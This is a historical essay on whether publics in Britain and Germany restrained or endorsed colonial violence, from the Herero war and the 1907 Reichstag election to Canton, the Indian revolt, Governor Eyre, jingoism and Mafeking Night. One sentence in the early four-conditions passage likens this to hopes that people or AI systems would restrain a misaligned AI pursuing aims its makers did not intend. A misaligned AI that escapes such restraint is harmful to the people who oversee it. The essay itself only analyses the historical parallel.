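# Home publics that endorsed colonial violence, from the Herero genocide to jingoism

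## Why people expected voters at home to restrain colonial wars

In December 1906 a majority of the Reichstag, the German Empire's elected lower house, refused to fund more of the war in German South West Africa (now Namibia), where German troops had been fighting the Herero and then the Nama since 1904. That majority included the Catholic Centre Party and the Social Democrats, according to Weitzel (2022). The chancellor dissolved the house, and in January 1907 voters elected a new majority, which granted the money.

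Many critics of empire accepted that soldiers and settlers overseas would do terrible things, but they trusted the public at home in Europe, in whose name the army fought, to restrain the violence. Sometimes that public did hold its government back. But in several British wars between 1857 and 1920, and in the German war against the Herero and Nama, large parts of it cheered the violence, voted for it or paid for it.

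### The hope, as Gladstone put it

On 26 November 1879 William Gladstone, the former Liberal prime minister, spoke to a ladies' meeting of about 750 people at Dalkeith, near Edinburgh. He was campaigning for the seat of Midlothian and against the Conservative government's wars. *Remember The Rights of The Savage*, by Little and Gladstone, gives the text with an introduction. Gladstone described Zulus who had set their "naked bodies" against modern artillery and died by the thousand. He then turned to Afghanistan, where British troops had burned hill villages the winter before. His listeners had seen brief reports of the burnings, but he told them what the reports omitted, that the men who resisted died and the women and children went out into the snow to perish. He asked them, "If they resisted, would not you have done the same?"

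An appeal like this can stop a war only if four things hold:

1. **News.** Word of the violence reaches people at home.
2. **Sympathy.** They care about the people who suffer it.
3. **A lever.** They have some hold on the government, through votes, the budget or public shame.
4. **Timing.** The lever works before the damage is done.

Voters would restrain a colonial war only if all four conditions held. If each held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about a quarter of the time. (They are not fully independent, since people who care look for news.) The hope that the people or AI systems behind a misaligned AI, one with aims its makers did not intend, would restrain it depends on the same conditions.

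Gladstone himself saw most of the weak points in this expectation. He complained that the public had little except official accounts of the Afghan war. He reminded his audience that the mass of the British population had enthusiastically supported the war against the American colonists, and he saw the same "pernicious fanaticism" in the Britain of the previous three years, when war fever gave English the word jingoism. The women in front of him had no vote, so he could only ask them to raise their voices. Any restraint would also come too late for the Zulus, because the army had already beaten them and burned their villages.

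He still won Midlothian and became prime minister in April 1880. Biagini (2004), who disputes the common picture of Gladstone as an idealist, calls the Midlothian speeches a lasting monument to a certain liberal tradition in international relations. The Afghan war was unfinished when Gladstone took office, and his government withdrew the troops in 1881, so the election did not come entirely too late to restrain that war. But he had also campaigned against the Conservatives' finances, and the result doesn't show how many people changed their vote because of the burned villages.

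### What a public can endorse, and how anyone can tell

The same difficulty arises when voters support a war rather than restrain it. A man who wants his country to win but has no idea how its soldiers are fighting has endorsed only the war. One who reads about the burned villages and goes on supporting the war has endorsed its methods. One who thinks the army is too soft and wants more villages burned has endorsed methods harsher than those in use. Evidence that people wanted to win is easy to find, and it is easy to mistake for evidence that they approved of the methods.

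Votes are the usual evidence of public opinion on a colonial war, but a voter may have chosen a candidate for his religion or his views on the price of bread. Turnout misleads too. After the German election of 1907, most observers believed that the government's colonial campaign had roused patriots who had been too lazy to vote in 1903. Eugen Würzburger, who directed the Royal Saxon Statistical Office, rejected this in an article the same year. Retallack and Dufour, in *The »Non-Voter«*, report his conclusion that normal causes such as severe illness almost always keep 8 to 10 percent of eligible men from the polls. If he was right, considerably fewer patriots had stayed home out of laziness in 1903 than people supposed.

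Crowds can be more specific, because their banners and chants may name what they are celebrating. But they can't show how many people agree. Some people come for the festivities, and opponents tend to stay home when crowds are breaking windows. Britain also had crowds on both sides. Gladstone put his total audience in the Midlothian campaign at 86,930, within two years of the London crowds that had shouted for war with Russia.

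Subscriptions are better evidence in one respect, since giving costs something and a fund has a stated purpose. Money for an officer disgraced over a massacre bears directly on methods, unlike money for soldiers' widows. But a few rich donors can make a fund look widely supported. Newspapers print arguments, so they are the most likely place to find someone defending a method or demanding a harsher one. An editor speaks only for himself and his owner, though, and readers may have bought the paper for something other than its opinions, such as the racing news.

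Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret because it is equally consistent with approval, boredom, fear and ignorance. Where people demonstrably knew about a method of colonial warfare and kept quiet, their silence shows that they did not restrain it, but not that they endorsed it.

### Who could vote

In Britain before 1867, only a small minority of people could vote a government out. Women and everyone under 21 had no vote, which excluded about three quarters of the population. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform*, calculates that at most 16.6 percent of adult men were on the register at the election of 1847, and probably nearer 15 percent, because some men qualified in more than one place. Most qualifications depended on property, and the share of men registered varied widely, from at most one in 50 in the Irish county of Mayo to more than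 half, on paper, in the English borough of Beverley, where the registers are especially unreliable. The overall rate changed little until the mid-1860s.

The Second Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to all male householders in the boroughs and to lodgers there who paid at least £10 a year in rent, and it lowered the property requirement in the counties. According to UK Parliament's *Second Reform Act 1867*, the act roughly doubled the electorate of England and Wales, from one million men to two. Until the secret ballot was introduced in 1872, voting was public, and a landlord or employer could find out how a man had voted. In 1884 a third act extended the borough rules to the counties, and a year later Parliament divided the country into more equal electoral districts, most with a single member. Even then, about 40 percent of men and all women had no vote, according to UK Parliament's *Third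 Reform Act 1884*. Street crowds and registered voters were therefore quite different groups, even at the end of the century. For example, the factory girls of Dalkeith, whom Gladstone thanked for their gift in 1879, could join a crowd but had no vote.

On paper, the Reichstag had a broader electorate than the House of Commons. Nearly every German man of 25 or over could vote for it, whatever he owned. The law promised a secret ballot from the start, but officials introduced envelopes and voting booths only in 1903. Before that, as Retallack and Dufour describe, many men stayed at home rather than anger an employer, a landowner or a priest. By 1907 a German worker could vote with more protection.

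Votes did not translate directly into seats. Each electoral district elected one deputy, who needed an absolute majority. If nobody won one, the two leading candidates met in a run-off. Suppose a Social Democrat gets 4,500 of 10,000 votes, a National Liberal 3,000 and a Centre Party man 2,500. The Centre's voters then decide the seat. If 2,100 of them go to the National Liberal and 400 to the Social Democrat, the National Liberal wins by 5,100 to 4,900, although seven in ten voters had first voted for someone else. Parties bargained over these second-round votes, and a man who voted in a run-off may have been choosing only the candidate he disliked less.

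The districts were also badly unequal in population. Nobody redrew them between 1871 and 1918, while millions of Germans moved to the cities, so a rural vote came to count for far more than an urban one. Suppose nine rural districts had 10,000 voters each and one city district had 100,000. A party that won each rural district by 6,000 to 4,000 and lost the city by 40,000 to 60,000 would take nine of the ten seats, despite trailing its rival by 94,000 votes to 96,000.

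Real results were less extreme but skewed in the same direction, so a majority of seats in the Reichstag did not prove a majority in the country. In 1912 the Social Democrats won close to 35 percent of the vote but only 28 percent of the seats (110 of 397). In 1907 opponents of Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow outpolled his supporters on the first ballot by 5,896,000 to 4,925,500, according to a cable in *A Dominating Influence in the Reichstag*, from the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

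### What the two parliaments controlled

Neither parliament had to approve a colonial war before it began. In Britain, ministers decided on war in the name of the Crown. The House of Commons could then refuse them money, or withdraw its confidence and force them to resign or call an election. These powers were strong but hard to use, because a member who disliked a war in Asia had to be ready to bring down his own party's government over it. Wars fought from India were even harder to restrain, since the Indian treasury bore much of the cost. Britain could still end up paying, however. In June 1853 a member warned the Commons that it would ultimately have to provide for the consequences of such wars and should therefore insist on full information, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

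The Reichstag's hold on the government was weaker. The emperor appointed the chancellor, and the deputies could not dismiss him. But they had to approve the budget, including any extra money the government needed during the year. In 1906 they refused a request for 29 million marks to support the colonial troops and build a railway that would also serve the army, as the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Der Reichstag und die „Hottentottenwahl“ von 1907* explains. ("Hottentot" was a derogatory word for the Nama.) *Bernhard von Bülow Dissolves the Reichstag over the Colonial Issue* records the chancellor's response. Bülow told the house that a government must not let parties dictate how many troops it needed in the field, that parties could accept or reject demands because they bore no responsibility, and that he would do his duty "with trust in the German people". If the deputies refused the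 money, he could call an election and ask voters to replace them.

Bülow himself said that the sum was small, that the campaign had already cost hundreds of millions, and that the troops were about to defeat the last resistance. The museum dates the bloody suppression of the Herero rising to October 1904, more than two years before the vote, so the refusal came much too late to help the Herero. It might have helped the Nama, who were still fighting.

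Deputies also didn't need much sympathy for a colonial war's victims to vote against it. The Centre Party had backed the government's colonial policy fairly consistently since the early 1890s, and Lahmann, in *The Emergence of a Pro-colonial German Reichstag 1907*, ties that support to financial restraint in the colonies and freedom for Catholic missions. A deputy who votes against a war because it is expensive helps its victims as much as one who is horrified by it, but he is more likely to change his mind if the war becomes cheaper.

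Nobody living in the colonies elected a member of the British or German parliament, so a Burmese or Herero family could influence either one only if someone in Europe chose to act on their behalf.

### How news travelled

People in Europe first had to hear what had happened. Until the 1860s, when telegraph lines first linked India with Britain, news from Asia came by ship and took weeks. By 1907 a telegram could cross the world in a day. The Berlin cable with the German election figures, dated 4 February, reached New Zealand at 8.10 the next morning, when it was still evening in Berlin. But telegrams were expensive and therefore short, and in a colonial war the army often controlled the line, so the general's version tended to arrive first.

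Other channels were slower but gave more detail. War correspondents travelled with the troops and depended on them for food, protection and permission to send anything. Soldiers wrote home about things correspondents had missed or left out, and families sometimes passed the letters to a local newspaper, though a letter might be boasting or hearsay. Missionaries often knew the language and the victims, and they had supporters in Europe who read their reports, but they needed the colonial government's permission to keep working. Once a story reached a politician at home, he could spread it quickly. The Spectator of 29 November 1879 said seventy reporters were in the audience of about 2,000 at Gladstone's first big Midlothian speech.

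Faster news did not guarantee that anyone would pay attention. In 1853 Richard Cobden, a Radical member of Parliament, reviewed the official papers on Britain's recent war in Burma. His *How Wars Are Got Up in India* traces the war to fines that the governor of Rangoon had imposed on two British captains. The captains claimed £1,920, but the Government of India cut the claim to about £920 and sent Commodore Lambert to collect it. It ordered him to check the captains' story, ask the governor for the money before appealing to the Burmese king, and commit no act of hostility without further instructions. Within days of arriving in November 1851, Lambert bypassed the governor and appealed to the king's court. The Government of India then told him that he had "exercised a sound discretion".

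Parliament received the first papers in June 1852, more than six months later. Cobden opposed the war, but he based his account entirely on those papers, and he suspected that the full letters would look worse than the cut versions the government had printed. Anyone in Parliament could have done the same, but Cobden wrote that he could not find anybody, "in or out of Parliament", who had read the papers.

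## Britain from the China election of 1857 to the Jingoes of 1878

On 3 March 1857 the House of Commons voted by 263 to 247 for Richard Cobden's motion censuring the government over the British bombardment of Canton (now Guangzhou), in southern China. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, called an election rather than resign. He won, and Cobden lost his seat.

### Canton and the election of 1857

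The quarrel began in October 1856, when Chinese officials boarded the *Arrow*, a Chinese-owned boat whose Hong Kong registration had lapsed, and arrested most of its crew on suspicion of piracy. The British consul demanded an apology for an insult to the flag. When none came, the navy shelled Canton. According to the 1857 *Political Summary* in Punch, a satirical weekly, the attackers carried fire-balls and torches into the western suburbs, which burned for two days as shells from the ships helped the fire to spread.

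Voters almost certainly knew about the bombardment. The Commons had debated it for four nights, the newspapers printed the speeches, and Palmerston raised it in his address to the electors of Tiverton, his own seat. He blamed "an insolent barbarian" in authority at Canton who, he said, had violated the British flag.

Polling ran from 27 March to 24 April. Palmerston's Whigs and their allies won 377 of the 654 seats, 53 more than at the previous election, and the Conservatives fell by 66 to 264. The Whig side received 464,127 votes to the Conservatives' 239,712, though many men could cast two votes and many districts had no contest. Cobden had given up his seat in the West Riding of Yorkshire to stand in Huddersfield, where he lost to a newcomer to politics. His allies John Bright and Thomas Milner Gibson lost both seats in Manchester.

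Historians disagree about whether China decided the result of the 1857 election. Those who call it the "Chinese election" can point out that the censure over Canton caused it, that Palmerston campaigned on Canton, and that the best-known critics of the bombardment lost. A. J. P. Taylor described it as a plebiscite on one man, with no issue except whether Palmerston should be prime minister. Some evidence from the time supports him. Marx's *The Defeat of Cobden, Bright and Gibson*, written for a New York newspaper during the polling, quotes a claim that most candidates offered "a general support to Lord Palmerston" as their best qualification. Palmerston also had the credit for finishing the Crimean War. Cobden and Bright had opposed that war, and Manchester's voters could have thrown Bright out for that alone.

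Other cases are also hard to interpret. *Result of the Election*, also by Marx, names several Peelites (followers of the late Sir Robert Peel) who lost their seats. One of them, Edward Cardwell, had voted with Palmerston on the budget and then backed Cobden's motion because, Marx claimed, he feared the tide was about to turn. Voters may have punished him for backing the motion or for changing sides so often.

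Palmerston's popularity probably won him more votes than Canton did, but the two are hard to separate, because he was popular partly for using the navy against foreigners who crossed him, as he did at Canton. The burning of a Chinese suburb did him no visible harm with the small, mostly propertied electorate of 1857. Those voters endorsed a war whose methods they had some chance to know about, although nothing suggests that they asked for harsher ones.

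The election affected the war by replacing a Commons that had just condemned the bombardment with one that would fund further attacks. British and French troops captured Canton at the end of December. The defeated critics soon returned to the Commons, Bright and Gibson within the year for other towns and Cobden in 1859.

### The demand for vengeance during the Indian revolt

Some of the troops bound for China had to go to India first. In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Bengal army, whom the British called sepoys, mutinied at Meerut, starting a revolt that spread across much of northern India. The news took about six weeks to reach London, where ministers played it down. According to *Popular British Interpretations of ‘the Mutiny’*, the minister responsible for India told the Commons on 29 June that he expected the next mail to bring word of Delhi's capture.

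The next mails brought reports of massacres, some of them true. In late June the besieged British garrison at Cawnpore (now Kanpur) accepted an offer of safe passage down the Ganges, and the rebels fired on the boats as people boarded. They imprisoned the surviving women and children in a house and killed them on 15 July. According to History News Network, British troops used the town's name as their war cry for the rest of the revolt.

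Other reports were false, and people in Britain could have found that out sooner. The most inflammatory described mutilated women and children arriving in Calcutta and England. Hansard's *Papers moved for* records a Commons debate of early 1858 in which Henry Rich, a member who wanted the reprisals curbed, rebutted these stories. The committee that collected money for British victims of the revolt had searched England for six weeks to two months without finding a single mutilated survivor. Lady Canning, the governor-general's wife, reported that none had been found in Calcutta either. Another member, Charles Buxton, said that senior officials in India had investigated the tales of rape and torture and judged them much exaggerated and in some cases baseless.

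By then the demand for revenge had peaked. Rich dated the worst of the outcry for "indiscriminate slaughter" to the previous autumn, and Buxton, who was pleading for mercy, admitted that he and everyone else had joined the cry for vengeance. The main target in Britain was Lord Canning, the governor-general of India. On 31 July 1857 his government had issued resolutions telling officers to avoid unnecessary severity and to distinguish between degrees of guilt, though it accepted that officers might need to "strike terror" when they first restored order in a district. His critics still nicknamed him "Clemency" Canning. Allingham and Landow's *The Clemency of Canning* reproduces the cartoon that Punch printed under that title on 24 October. Two weeks later Punch showed him protecting "the Poor Sepoy".

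Much of this support was for methods harsher than the official ones. William Vansittart told the Commons in the same debate that every mutineer must die, and that Canning's plan to pay off and discharge some of the returning sepoys amounted to "rupees and immunity". Rich described a proposal in the Calcutta newspapers to turn the whole province of Oude (Awadh) into a slaughterhouse and drive the survivors into the swamps to starve. When a Captain Scott called out "Hear, hear", Rich invited him to stand up and defend the idea.

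The second cartoon shows only what an editor expected his readers to enjoy. The Victorian Web's commentary on it, *Too "Civil" By Half*, concludes too quickly that the British public "obviously wanted bloody justice". In October, Britain held a national day of fasting and prayer over the revolt. Some newspapers had urged preachers to use it for recruitment and revenge, but *The Day of Humiliation*, an article in Bentley's Miscellany, reported with relief that nearly all the clergy had refused. *Public perceptions of 1857* describes a broad range of attitudes in print. Calls for vengeance were loud and respectable but never unanimous, and nobody counted how many people supported them.

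The first wave of reprisals came too early for opinion at home to have driven it. London heard of the mutiny in the third week of June, and a reply took roughly another six weeks to reach India, so nothing in the London papers could have influenced an officer there before August. Canning's resolutions of 31 July show that the killing was already out of hand by then. In June, Colonel James Neill's men were hanging people in large numbers around Allahabad, before the murder of the women and children at Cawnpore and before news of it reached England. Rich likewise described a "savage cry" that started in India and found an echo in Britain.

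After August, British opinion and the conduct of officers in India could influence each other. Officers sent home cheerful letters about the hangings, British newspapers printed them, and copies reached India, where, Rich complained, they did further mischief. Buxton read out several examples. One magistrate boasted that he had hanged 95 people and hoped to reach a hundred the next day. In one district the British hanged the headman of every village where they found damaged telegraph wires. An officer told readers in England not to be alarmed by the governor-general's proclamations, because "We do not care one straw for them". He evidently assumed that his readers would rather hear about hangings than about mercy. If other officers assumed the same, approval from home made it easier for them to ignore Canning. That is probably the most that British opinion contributed to the killing, and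 the evidence for even this is indirect.

Ministers in London did not order the reprisals, but they made little effort to stop them. Rich told Henry Baillie, who answered for the government, that a British officer had tried, convicted and executed 149 soldiers of an allied Indian prince in one day. Baillie replied that the government had sent no special instructions on martial law because the practice was to leave that to commanders on the spot. He added that he had little fear that such excesses had taken place.

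Those who wanted harsher methods did not get them as official policy. Canning kept his post, and in November 1858 the queen's proclamation offered pardon to rebels who had taken no part in the murder of British subjects. By then British forces had crushed most of the revolt.

### Who paid for Governor Eyre's defence, and why

In Jamaica the violence clearly came before the British public's endorsement of it, because the killing was over within weeks. On 11 October 1865 several hundred Black Jamaicans, angry about unfair courts and the lack of land, marched on the courthouse at Morant Bay. The militia fired on them, and the crowd burned the building and killed 18 people. Edward Eyre, the governor, declared martial law in the surrounding county for a month. Government forces killed 439 people, flogged about 600, many of them women, and destroyed at least 1,000 homes. Eyre also had George William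 Gordon, a member of the Jamaican assembly and his most persistent critic, arrested in Kingston, where martial law did not apply, and shipped to Morant Bay. A court martial of three junior officers convicted Gordon of treason, and soldiers hanged him two days later.

Eyre lost his post after an official inquiry called some of the floggings "positively barbarous". The public dispute was about whether he should also stand trial. The Jamaica Committee, which Liberals, Radicals and anti-slavery campaigners had founded in December 1865, wanted to prosecute him for murder. Its first chairman, Buxton, resigned because he thought a murder charge went too far, though he continued to criticise Eyre. The philosopher and MP John Stuart Mill replaced him. Eyre's admirers responded in the late summer of 1866 by setting up the Eyre Defence Fund to pay his lawyers.

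Both sides included well-known writers and scientists. Econlib lists Thomas Carlyle, John Ruskin, Charles Dickens, Charles Kingsley and Alfred Tennyson as supporters of Eyre, and Mill, Bright, Herbert Spencer, Thomas Henry Huxley and Charles Darwin as opponents. The physicist John Tyndall also supported Eyre, while Thomas Hughes, who wrote *Tom Brown's Schooldays*, sat on the Jamaica Committee. Eyre's other backers included many peers, army officers and bishops.

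Eyre's defenders had various reasons for supporting him. Carlyle, the historian, admired strong rulers and had argued in print since 1849 that freed slaves who wouldn't work should be forced to with the whip. The Spectator of 15 September 1866 reported that he had told the fund he could give it only his personal support and moral influence, and it judged Carlyle utterly ignorant of the actual governor. Tyndall said openly that he did not regard an Englishman and a Black Jamaican as "convertible terms" when it came to legal protection. Others compared the rising to the revolt in India and believed Eyre's claim that he had saved the white population from massacre.

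Fear of disorder at home also increased support for Eyre. In July 1866 a crowd demanding votes for working men broke down the railings of Hyde Park, and some leading members of the Jamaica Committee supported that campaign. Nervous property owners saw Eyre's suppression of a riot as a useful precedent. The radical Reynolds's Newspaper, which opposed such repression, warned that only fear of the consequences kept the Tories from treating London workers as Eyre had treated Jamaicans. When Eyre's friends gave him a banquet in Southampton that August, working people held a rival meeting to protest.

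Even Mill, Eyre's leading opponent, did not argue mainly from concern for the victims. He wrote in October 1866 that on this occasion he was standing up for law, "the first necessity of human society", and not for Black Jamaicans or for liberty, though the case deeply concerned both. This was a shrewd appeal to people who cared little about Jamaica, but it left the flogged women and burned villages in the background, since the prosecutions centred on Gordon.

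Of the four episodes, the fund is the best evidence that British people endorsed the methods of colonial violence. Donors had the facts, since the inquiry's report had reached Parliament in June 1866, before the fund opened. In The Spectator of 3 November, a correspondent who regretted Tennyson's donation referred to the "439 persons put to death" as common knowledge. Eyre's supporters argued that he had been right and hardly disputed what he had done.

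Still, donors who paid for a defence against a murder charge did not necessarily approve of every flogging. Some may have thought that dismissal was punishment enough, and at least one supporter, the clergyman and novelist Kingsley, avoided the matter. In a letter of August 1866 that The Victorian Web reproduces, he wrote that he had stood by a good man without committing himself on "the Jamaican details". His old friend John Ludlow, who had joined the Jamaica Committee, was amazed to find him on the other side.

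Support for Eyre went well beyond the donors. In March 1867 magistrates in the Shropshire town of Market Drayton refused to send him for trial, and people cheered and rang the church bells. A month later the Lord Chief Justice spent nearly six hours explaining to a London grand jury why it should indict two of the officers responsible for Gordon's death, but the jurors refused. Another grand jury dismissed the last charges against Eyre in June 1868, and his supporters then collected more than 10,000 signatures on a petition asking Parliament to pay his legal bills. Mill concluded that the English middle classes did not want British officials tried for abuses against Black people. He lost his seat in Parliament in 1868, partly because Eyre's supporters campaigned against him.

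This helped protect Eyre and his officers from punishment. A colonial governor who followed the case would have learned that he might lose his job for a massacre but would probably not go to prison. Mill hoped that the trouble and expense of the trials would themselves be a deterrent. The Conservatives at first declined to pay Eyre's expenses, because they were wary of the working men who had just gained the vote, but Gladstone's government reimbursed him in 1872.

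### The song, the crowds and the word "jingo"

The London crowds that shouted for war in 1878 wanted to fight Russia, a great power with a large army, so they were not endorsing violence against a colonised people. Russia had invaded the Ottoman Empire in April 1877, and Benjamin Disraeli's Conservative government feared that it would take Constantinople and threaten the route to India. Britain did not go to war with Russia that year, so the public had no British methods to approve or condemn. Turkish troops had massacred some 12,000 Bulgarians in 1876, and Gladstone had roused a great deal of public anger about the killings, but the war party still wanted to defend the Ottoman Empire.

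The word "jingo" comes from a song that G. W. Hunt wrote and Gilbert MacDermott, a music-hall star, was probably performing by early May 1877. Its chorus ran "We don't want to fight, but by jingo if we do", followed by a claim that Britain had the ships, the men and the money. ("By jingo" was a mild oath, perhaps a stand-in for "by Jesus".) Word Histories' *origin and meanings of ‘jingo’* (2017) quotes a trade paper that reported an enthusiastic audience that month. It also quotes the historian Dave Russell, who points out that the singers promise to fight only if Russia goes too far. Russell thinks the song acquired some of its warlike reputation when Conservatives who did want a war adopted it. Other performers brought out similar numbers, such as "We Mean to Keep our Empire in the East". Music halls staged patriotic songs because they were popular, but people who sang along had not necessarily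 considered whether Britain should send an army to Turkey.

According to Cunningham's *Jingoism*, the campaign against war seemed to be winning for some weeks at the end of 1877. Then opponents began to break up its meetings. Fighting broke out in Trafalgar Square on 30 December, and the disruption became regular from late January. On 9 February 1878, a London cable to the Waikato Times, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that a mob had smashed the windows of Gladstone's house and of the Daily News, a Liberal paper.

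The biggest clash came in Hyde Park on Sunday 24 February. *A Meeting Dispersed*, a Reuter cable, told New Zealand readers that an "immense Conservative demonstration" had scattered a large peace meeting. The Spectator of 2 March put attendance at 80,000 to 120,000 but said that most people had come to watch and that the active groups on both sides were much smaller. The size of the crowd is therefore a poor measure of support for war. Some of the war party rushed the platform, slapped the radical Charles Bradlaugh and threatened to throw another speaker into the lake. Others marched to Gladstone's house in Harley Street, attacked the police and stoned his windows. Many religious working men had stayed away because the meeting was on a Sunday.

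The secularist George Jacob Holyoake gave the peace party a name for these people in a letter to the Daily News of 13 March, calling them "the Jingoes", the new tribe of music-hall patriots. He later claimed the coinage with some pride, although World Wide Words finds the word in the same newspaper two days before his letter. "Jingoism" appeared in the Illustrated London News on 16 March. The label was an insult, so it is a poor guide to who the Jingoes were. Holyoake described them as regulars of racecourses, pubs and low music halls. Cunningham's research on the men who broke up meetings found that medical students were prominent among them, and that they had many links with the Conservative Party and overlapped with campaigns against imports and immigrants. Historians have also argued that jingoism appealed especially to clerks and others in the lower middle class who were anxious about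 their status, whereas J. A. Hobson, writing during the South African War, blamed the popular press and the herd instinct of city crowds.

It's also doubtful that the crowds changed policy much. The foreign secretary, Lord Derby, had resisted strong measures against Russia and left office in March 1878. Cunningham writes that he lost his job when Disraeli gave way to the Jingoes. But *Inner cabinet 1878* traces the pressure on Derby to the Cabinet, and notes that Disraeli had wanted a more active foreign policy from the government's early years. If Disraeli already wanted to threaten Russia, he did not need a mob to persuade him. The crowds probably made it easier for him, because they frightened his opponents off the streets and made a firm line look popular. Diplomats settled the crisis at the Congress of Berlin that summer.

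The name "Jingo" outlasted the crisis of 1878, and opponents of the government soon applied it to the wars in Afghanistan and southern Africa, where British troops were burning villages.

### Gladstone's victory in 1880, and the slump

In March 1880 Disraeli, by now Lord Beaconsfield, asked the country to judge him on foreign affairs. His letter announcing the dissolution of Parliament, quoted in *England Under Gladstone*, presented the peace of Europe and England's ascendancy in its councils as the issues at stake. The Conservatives fell from 351 seats to 238 and the Liberals rose from 250 to 353, which suggests that the crowds of 1878 had not represented the voters.

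Gladstone had fought the campaign as a moral crusade against the Afghan and Zulu wars. Biagini argues that he expected an emotional appeal to humanity to win votes as effectively as one to national pride. Gladstone had opposed the bombardment of Canton alongside Cobden in 1857, when Palmerston beat them both. A similar argument had now apparently won a general election, with an electorate about twice as large.

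Beaconsfield thought that "hard times" had beaten him. This is a serious explanation, because governments often lose elections in a slump, regardless of foreign wars like the one in Afghanistan. Trade had been depressed for years, cheap American wheat was ruining British farmers, and the 1879 harvest was the worst of the century. Liberal candidates campaigned on the economy. In Oxford, for example, they concentrated on the bad trade figures and the government's thin record of domestic legislation.

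Some people rejected this at the time. The Spectator's *The causes of the crash* argued that English voters would have supported the government through the bad years if they had believed it was struggling honestly, as Northerners had done in the American Civil War. But the magazine had supported Gladstone, and its writers naturally preferred to think that the voters had agreed with them.

The geography of the result doesn't settle the matter either. Jackson (2014), in *Conservative Collapse*, summarises an article on the election in which Gladstone noted that the Liberals had won most of the big towns outside London by large majorities and had broken the Conservatives' hold on many rural counties. The county losses are what one would expect after a ruined harvest. London's exception fits the other explanation, since jingoism was strongest there. But London also depended less on factories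 than the northern towns did, so a manufacturing slump might have done less damage there.

The two explanations overlap, since a voter could resent the Afghan war because it killed Afghans or because it might raise his taxes. They may also be true of different people. A review in The Spectator (1968) of the historian Trevor Lloyd's study of the 1880 election sets out the idea that party workers need a moral cause, and that foreign and imperial questions can often stir them but seldom stir the masses. On this view, concern for the snow-bound villages of Afghanistan led Liberal volunteers to canvass voters who were mostly worried about work and bread.

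The slump probably explains more of the seats lost in 1880 than the wars do, though nobody can reliably measure either effect. Even so, the election is evidence against the idea that British voters always rewarded colonial violence, because Beaconsfield lost despite two recent wars and a diplomatic triumph over Russia.

Gladstone's voters got only limited restraint. He left Afghanistan, but he had never opposed the empire itself. Biagini explains that Gladstone did not extend the equal rights of nations to countries he thought had long ago forfeited their independence. Egypt was one of them, and in July 1882 his government had the navy bombard Alexandria. John Bright, who had lost his seat in the election over Canton, resigned from the Cabinet in protest.

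## British crowds and voters in the South African War, 1899–1900

In October 1899 Britain went to war with the Transvaal (officially the South African Republic) and the Orange Free State, two republics run by Boers, white farmers of mostly Dutch descent. Many people, most of them British, had moved to the Transvaal to work in its gold mines. Britain demanded full citizens' rights for them, which the Boers feared would lead to annexation. When Britain refused to withdraw its troops from the borders, the republics declared war and besieged the garrisons of Ladysmith, Kimberley and Mafeking. In December the Boers won three battles within eight days, which the British called Black Week. British reinforcements then relieved the three towns between February and May 1900 and took both capitals, Bloemfontein in March and Pretoria in June. The Boers fought on as guerrillas until May 1902. According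 to *Re-staging Mafeking in Muswell Hill*, an article on London's wartime charity carnivals, Britain sent nearly a quarter of a million men, not counting troops from the colonies.

The Jingoes of 1878 had shouted for a war that never came, but their successors got one in South Africa in 1899. Even Keir Hardie, a socialist critic of the war, called it the most popular that England had ever waged.

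### Mafeking Night

On the evening of 18 May 1900, London learned from a Reuters telegram that British troops had relieved Mafeking, a small frontier town that the Boers had besieged for seven months. Thousands of people poured into the West End to sing, drink and kiss strangers. Liverpool, Newcastle, Birmingham, York and Glasgow celebrated with fireworks, brass bands and factory sirens. The journalist T. Wemyss Reid, who kept a diary of the newspapers for a monthly review, described a crowd "of both sexes and all classes" and thought it almost dangerous to go out without a flag or some other patriotic emblem. The word "mafficking" comes from these celebrations.

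The crowds on Mafeking Night, the most famous evidence that the British public loved its empire, had other reasons to celebrate. Mafeking had little military value, but its relief rescued the garrison and the British civilians there. Someone who cheered may simply have been glad they were safe, whatever he thought of the war or of annexing the Transvaal.

The newspapers had also spent months preparing people for this moment, as Krebs shows in *Gender, Race, and the Writing of Empire*. Readers could follow a siege like a serial story, without understanding strategy, and wanted to find out how it ended. African runners carried reports out through the Boer lines, and the Daily Mail, a cheap new paper, used these reports to tell readers about the food stocks, the garrison's mood and the risk of surrender. One of its correspondents was Winston Churchill's aunt, Lady Sarah Wilson, whom the Boers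 had sent into the town in exchange for a prisoner. She described the commander, Colonel Robert Baden-Powell, as hilarious on stage at a Sunday concert and perfectly calm when shooting began a few hours later. In March 1900 the Daily Mail wrote that Baden-Powell, almost unknown six months earlier, had won the confidence of the whole empire.

Reid complained that winter that newsboys were shouting about great battles when London had no reliable news. In May he recorded that a new story of Mafeking's relief started every day and that people believed it with "pathetic eagerness", and he predicted that they would erupt with joy when the real news came. Lord Roberts, the commander-in-chief, had promised to relieve the town by 18 May, so people had a date to wait for. Krebs concludes that Mafeking Night was a middle-class party that the popular press had scheduled and promoted, and that it is better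 evidence of the power of newspapers than of support for imperialism.

This explains the timing and size of the crowds better than it explains their feelings. Newspapers could choose which siege to dramatise, but the suspense would not have sold many copies to readers who didn't care whether Britain won. The relief of Ladysmith had also set off joyful celebrations, although Krebs thinks it made a less gripping story. Some of the organising was local. Rudyard Kipling described the celebrations as the nation "letting itself go", but his wife noted in her diary that he had roused the inhabitants of their village, Rottingdean, to celebrate.

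Few people in the crowd can have understood that Baden-Powell made the food last through the siege partly by giving Africans less than whites. Sol Plaatje, an African court interpreter who kept a diary of the siege, recorded that the food stores closed to African refugees in February, on the understanding that they would leave the town. Soup kitchens opened for them only in April, and Baden-Powell charged for the horsemeat soup. J. Emerson Neilly, a correspondent who defended Baden-Powell, still wrote that probably hundreds of Africans had died of starvation or the diseases that come with it. The whites had a restricted diet, but none of the Daily Mail's reports suggested that they might starve.

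Readers in London got a milder version. Lady Sarah told them that no African who would walk to the nearest soup kitchen need starve. In May the Westminster Gazette printed a despatch from Baden-Powell reporting that Boers had shot dead nine African women trying to escape from the town at night. He did not add that his own rationing was meant to drive Africans out through the same Boer lines. A careful reader could have worked out that Africans were much hungrier than whites, but most people who cheered "B.-P." probably thought he had kept everyone alive. The celebrations are therefore poor evidence that anyone endorsed the starvation.

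### Who volunteered, and who gave money

Volunteering is more convincing evidence of support than cheering because volunteers risked their lives. The government had expected its regular troops to be enough, but after Black Week it gave in to public pressure and let part-time soldiers and civilians go to South Africa. More than 100,000 volunteers eventually served there. Public enthusiasm clearly affected the war here, because it gave the army men whom ministers had not planned to use.

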